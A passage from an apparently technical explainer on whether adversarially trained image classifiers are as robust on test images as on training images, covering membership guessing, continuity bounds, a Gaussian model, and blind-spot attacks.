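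Robust accuracies give a more direct estimate. An attacker can guess that an image was in the training set if it withstands every perturbation tried at a chosen ε. This guess is right with probability 1/2 plus half the robust generalisation gap. That probability is about 75% for the CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained in 2018, which had a gap of about 50 points. It is only 51% to 55% for the methods in the 2026 comparison that used no extra data, which had gaps of 2.9 to 10.4 points. These figures count misclassified images as failures, and a different ε could give the attacker a larger advantage.

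On simpler datasets, much of the extra distance from the decision boundary gained through adversarial training carried over to test images. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the average distance stayed higher for both training and test images than with standard training. On MNIST, the average l2 distance was nearly twice as large.

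## What does a match or a mismatch say about overfitting?

A match between the training and test profiles is evidence that the network is about as robust on new images from the same source as on the ones it learned from. How much we can infer about overfitting from a match depends on how robust the network is. A mismatch can come from overfitting, from differences between the two sets of images, or from how researchers measured robustness.

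Neither result shows whether the network was more robust on test images earlier in training, unless researchers also measured the profiles then.

### When the profiles match

A match is most informative when both profiles are high, because the robustness from adversarial training has then reached new images too. To measure how much carried over, compare the network with a version of the same architecture that had standard training:

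share carried over = gain in the test mean / gain in the training mean.

For relu_4_1024, one of the MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues tested, FGSM training raised the mean lower bound from 0.073 to 0.244 on training images and from about 0.07 to 0.223 on test images. The gain on test images was about nine-tenths of the gain on training images. This ratio is useful even when a significance test shows no significant difference, because it separates the robustness that FGSM training added from the robustness the network would have had without it.

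Good generalisation is only one possible explanation for a high match. The study may have used too few images, or the verifier may have stopped at about the same ε on both sets. The test set may also contain near-copies of training images, which would have similar robustness to the originals without showing how the network handles new images. Removing the near-copies and repeating the comparison would show whether they explain the match.

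If both profiles are low, the network learned little robustness and so had little to overfit. If the profiles match and the mean critical perturbation is 0.002 on both sets, training did not give the training images a large relative advantage, since the KS distance doesn't depend on scale. But the match doesn't show what would happen if adversarial training raised the mean on training images to 0.03. Most of that gain might not carry over to test images.

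### When training images are more robust

If the model is more robust on the training images at every ε, the natural explanation is that training pushed the boundary away from those images. The training images could also be easier, because of chance, a different mix of classes or a difference in how the two sets were collected.

Training on random halves of the images can also separate these explanations, and it would reveal the effect on single images. Two networks are enough, one trained on half A and the other on half B, with both halves measured on each network. Suppose the images in A are naturally more robust by δ on average, and training on an image adds τ to its robustness. The mean for A minus the mean for B is then δ + τ in the first network and δ − τ in the second. If these differences are 0.012 and −0.004, then τ is 0.008 and δ is 0.004.

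An advantage concentrated near the training radius has a more specific explanation, which is that the attack used in adversarial training searches only up to that radius. Training therefore pushes the network strongly to be robust on training images up to the radius, but does little to make it robust beyond. Suppose that every training image has a critical perturbation of 0.032, while the values for test images are spread evenly between 0.022 and 0.042. The means are equal, but at a training radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, robust accuracy is 100% on training images and 53% on test images. At 0.034 the order reverses, with 0% on training images and 40% on test images. A study that reports robust accuracy only at the training radius would find a large gap that a comparison of means would miss.

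The location of the widest gap alone doesn't prove this explanation. If accuracy on unperturbed images is similar for both sets, the gap is always widest somewhere between zero and the ε at which no image is classified correctly. Training a second network at another radius is a better test. If the network has overfitted to the perturbation size, the widest gap should move with the radius.

Sometimes the training and test sets differ only in their least robust images. Training may have made unusual training images robust one by one, while similar test images remain close to the decision boundary. If 5% of test images tolerate perturbations 0.02 smaller than their training counterparts do, the means differ by only 0.001, but those are the images an attacker would care about. A few wrong labels or verifier time-outs in the test set could produce the same pattern, so one should look at the images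 before blaming overfitting.

### When test images look more robust

A higher test profile doesn't rule out overfitting if the analysis drops misclassified images, even though overfitting should favour training images. Suppose that 90 of 100 images in each set are easy, with a critical perturbation of 0.05, and the other ten are hard. The network has memorised the hard training images and classifies them correctly, but with a critical perturbation of only 0.01. It misclassifies all the hard test images, so the analysis drops them.

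The mean is then 0.046 for training images and 0.05 for the remaining test images. The test profile looks better because the network misclassified the hardest test images, so the mean leaves them out. Counting those errors as zeros lowers the test mean to 0.045 and restores the small training advantage. If accuracy is about the same on both sets, this explanation fails, and an easier test sample or chance becomes more likely.

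### Does continuity force a match?

Similar images must, in a precise sense, have similar critical perturbations. One could therefore object that a match is no evidence about training, because training and test images come from the same source.

Let x and z be two images of the same class, and let c be the distance from an image to the nearest point that the network assigns to any other class. This is the critical perturbation for a correctly classified image and zero for a misclassified one. If z′ is the nearest such point to z, the triangle inequality gives

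‖x − z′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − z′‖ = ‖x − z‖ + c(z).

The network also gets z′ wrong as an altered version of x, so c(x) can't exceed the left-hand side. Swapping x and z gives the same inequality in the other direction. Together,

|c(x) − c(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖.

Now pair every training image with a test image of the same class, assuming equal numbers in each class. Within each pair, the critical perturbations differ by at most the distance between the images. The Wasserstein distance between two profiles is the smallest average difference that any pairing of their values can achieve, so

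Wasserstein distance between the profiles ≤ average distance between paired images.

The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proves a closely related theorem to study when robustness learned from computer-generated images carries over to real ones. The theorem shows that the mean critical perturbations of two sets of images differ by at most the average distance between images under the best pairing within each class. It assumes that both sets have the same class shares, and it counts misclassified images as zero. The proof uses the same triangle inequality and is correct. The theorem holds for any classifier, including one fitted to one of the two sets, so it also applies to training and test images. The bound on whole profiles is slightly stronger, because two means can't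 differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between their profiles.

Sehwag and colleagues also show that no smaller bound would always hold. Moving every image a fixed fraction of the way towards its nearest adversarial example lowers the mean critical perturbation by exactly the average distance moved.

The continuity argument is weak in its second part, because images from the same source are usually much farther from each other than from the decision boundary. Sehwag and colleagues measured the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real CIFAR-10 image for seven generative models and found values between 8.96 and 10.10. They don't name the norm, but the values are plausible for l2, where a distance of 9 means a typical difference of 0.16 per colour value. Matching each image with its nearest neighbour gives the smallest possible average distance, so the bound for these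 generated images is at least about 9, compared with the usual l2 radius of about 0.5 for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

Real training and test images are probably not much closer together. A bound of 9 would allow almost any mismatch, including the difference of about 1 in mean distance that Li and Zhang found for a network with 100 training images. The l∞ norm doesn't help on MNIST, because two handwritten digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which puts them almost 1 apart. The average difference between training and test means in the 12 MNIST networks was 0.004, about 250 times smaller than that.

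Training and test images can have different robustness profiles even when tolerance varies continuously between images. Li and Li constructed a classifier that protects a radius δ around each training image. The guaranteed tolerance is δ at the training image and shrinks one for one with distance from it, reaching zero at distance δ, so a test image farther away gains no guaranteed tolerance.

Pixel distance is also a poor guide to whether robustness carries over. Of the seven generative models, E2GAN produced the images closest to real ones, at a distance of 8.96, and a network trained on them reached 39.6% robust accuracy on real test images. Images from a diffusion model were slightly farther away, at 9.34, but a network trained on them reached 53.1%.

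The bound is useful only for near-copies. If every test image had a training partner within 0.002, the Wasserstein distance between the profiles would be at most 0.002. Even then, the KS distance could be 1, because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences in robustness. Continuity therefore doesn't guarantee that the profiles of clearly different images will match, so a match between them is a finding about the network.

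### A model with an exact solution

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) studies why adversarial training would widen the gap in one case and narrow it in another, using a model simple enough to solve. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each example consists of d numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight θ between −γ and γ, adds the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. The loss is −y times the sum, and the loss gap is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples.

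For each of the d numbers, let u be the average of that number times y over the n training examples. It has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. Standard training sets the number's weight θ to γ if u is positive and to −γ if it is negative. Adversarial training with an l∞ radius ε adds a penalty of ε|θ| for each weight, because an attacker can shift every number by ε in the harmful direction. The best weight is then zero unless |u| exceeds ε.

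For the adversarial case, Hayes uses a different solution, taken from *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020). This solution gives the weight the wrong sign whenever |u| is smaller than ε. The proof shows that the weight must have the same sign as u, but the maximisation step omits this condition. The error matters little in the 2020 paper, which compares the test losses of adversarially trained and standard classifiers, because it doubles the difference at every n without changing where the difference rises or falls.

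For the loss gap, the error matters more. The formula for standard training is right:

standard loss gap = dγσ √(2/(πn)) · e^(−nμ²/2σ²).

With the correct weights, adversarial training multiplies this gap by

e^(−nε²/2σ²) · cosh(nμε/σ²), where cosh(t) = (e^t + e^(−t))/2.

The published formula gives twice the correct factor, minus one. For nμ²/2σ² = 2 and ε = μ, that is 6.4 instead of 3.7. The two formulas always agree on which kind of training has the larger loss gap. But Hayes also derives negative loss gaps when ε is above 2μ and n is large enough, and these disappear with the correct weights.

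A loss gap is not yet a difference between profiles. For a linear classifier, the l∞ distance from an example to the boundary is

y × (weighted sum) / (sum of the absolute weights),

with negative values for misclassified examples. Dividing by the weights makes a large difference, as the case μ = σ = 1 with four training examples shows. The distances are means over examples, for classifiers with at least one non-zero weight:

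| Training radius ε | Weights that are not zero | Loss gap relative to standard training | Mean distance, training examples | Mean distance, new examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 100% | 1 | 1.008 | 0.954 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 2.3 | 1.143 | 0.997 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.7 | 1.399 | 1.000 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5 | 2.187 | 1.000 | 1.187 |

With standard training, a weight depends only on the sign of u, which is almost always positive here, so the choice of training sample hardly matters. At ε = 1 the classifier keeps the half of the weights whose training averages were above the true mean by chance. New examples don't exceed that mean on average, so both gaps widen.

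At ε = 2 the loss gap is only half as large as with standard training, because nearly all the weights are zero. The few that remain belong to the averages that chance raised most, so the difference in distance to the boundary is larger than at any smaller ε. This difference grows with ε for every choice of n, μ and σ. It equals σ²/n times the rate at which the remaining weights become zero as ε rises, and for a normally distributed average that rate always increases.

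In this model, adversarial training can widen or narrow the loss gap, but it can only widen the difference between the means of the training and test profiles. Checking whether the profiles match therefore requires comparing critical perturbations, even when the loss gap is small.

The model also illustrates why robustness needs more data. At ε = μ, the difference in mean distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it from 0.4 to 0.04 requires increasing the number of examples from four to 400. With standard training, the difference shrinks exponentially. Schmidt and colleagues proved a similar result for a related Gaussian model, where a single example can be enough for good accuracy but l∞ robustness needs significantly more.

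In this model, all d numbers are equally informative and the mean distance for new examples can't exceed μ whatever the weights are, so adversarial training can barely improve robustness on new examples. But some features of real images withstand perturbations better than others, and a network that learns to rely on those features becomes more robust on new images too, as the PGD-trained MNIST networks did.

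Hayes also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. With 200 to 500 images, adversarial training at 8/255 made it harder to infer from the loss which images the network had trained on. With more images, the loss gap fell faster for standard training, and training images became easier to identify in the adversarially trained networks. The model predicts this reversal because a small ε narrows the loss gap when n is below about σ²/μ² and widens it when n is larger. But the experiment measured losses, not robustness profiles, so adversarial training on the small subsets may still have moved the training and test profiles farther apart.

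### Distance from the training data

If adversarial training makes a network robust mainly near the training images, test images that resemble them should be more robust than unusual ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using adversarially trained networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because pixel distance is a poor measure of resemblance, they compared the values that a late layer of a network computes for each image. They measured a test image's distance from the training data as its average l2 distance, in these values, to the five nearest training images.

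They then attacked the correctly classified test images, allowing perturbations up to the training radius. On all three datasets, the attack tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. This held whether the values came from a network with standard or adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images were close to the training data, and the attack succeeded on 9.7% and 6.4% of them. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 37.9%.

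This could explain why profiles can match on MNIST and differ on CIFAR-10. If nearly every test image is close to some training images, most of the robustness learned in training will carry over to the test set. However, the comparison between datasets is weak evidence, because there are only three and each had a different training radius. The average distance, scaled to make the datasets comparable, was also slightly smaller for MNIST (0.399) than for Fashion-MNIST (0.423), even though the attack succeeded more often on MNIST.

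The trend within each dataset is more persuasive, but it doesn't prove that missing training data causes the fragility. A truck that looks much like a car is far from typical trucks and close to the boundary, so it might be fragile however many trucks the network had seen. To test this, one could remove a test image's nearest relatives from the training set, retrain the network, and check whether that image's critical perturbation falls more than after removing the same number of random training images.

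### What even a precise match leaves open

Even if a study with thousands of images shows that two profiles agree to within one percentage point at every ε, the result only describes whole sets of images. It can show that 5% of the images in each set fail below ε = 0.02, but not whether a particular new image will.

The match may also fail in another norm. For an image with d pixel values, the critical perturbations in l∞ and l2 satisfy

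c∞ ≤ c₂ ≤ √d · c∞.

On MNIST, √d is 28, so an image with an l∞ value of 0.05 can have an l2 value anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4. Training and test images could therefore have identical l∞ profiles and very different l2 profiles in a deep network. In a linear classifier, a match in one norm implies a match in the other, because the ratio between the two values is the same for every image.

A match between training and test images also does not show that a model will be as robust on images from a different source, even if the images differ only slightly and accuracy stays about the same. Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast of MNIST test images by 10%, which changed no pixel by more than 0.05. Accuracy went from 98.2% to 98.3%, but the success rate of attacks with perturbations up to 0.3 rose from 9.7% to 75.2%.

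Each altered image is so close to its original that, by the continuity bound, its critical perturbation can have fallen by at most 0.05. Almost all images that withstood 0.3 before must therefore still withstand 0.25. This is consistent with the results, in which the attack succeeded on only 15.2% of the altered images with perturbations up to 0.27, so most of the newly vulnerable ones failed between 0.27 and 0.3.

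Larger changes to the images reduced robustness more. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast by 30% and brightened the background, accuracy was still 98.1%, but the attack succeeded on 99.95% of images even with perturbations limited to 0.21. Without the brightening, the same contrast reduction barely changed the images' distances from the training data, measured in the network's internal values, yet attacks up to 0.21 still succeeded on 82% of them. That distance therefore can't fully explain which images are vulnerable to attack.

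An attacker who can choose the image has a further advantage. If 2% of images fail at a perturbation too small to notice, an attacker who can pick from 100 random images has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that fails. This probability is the same for training and test images when their profiles match. The attacker can also lower an image's contrast before perturbing it, and neither profile covers images altered this way.
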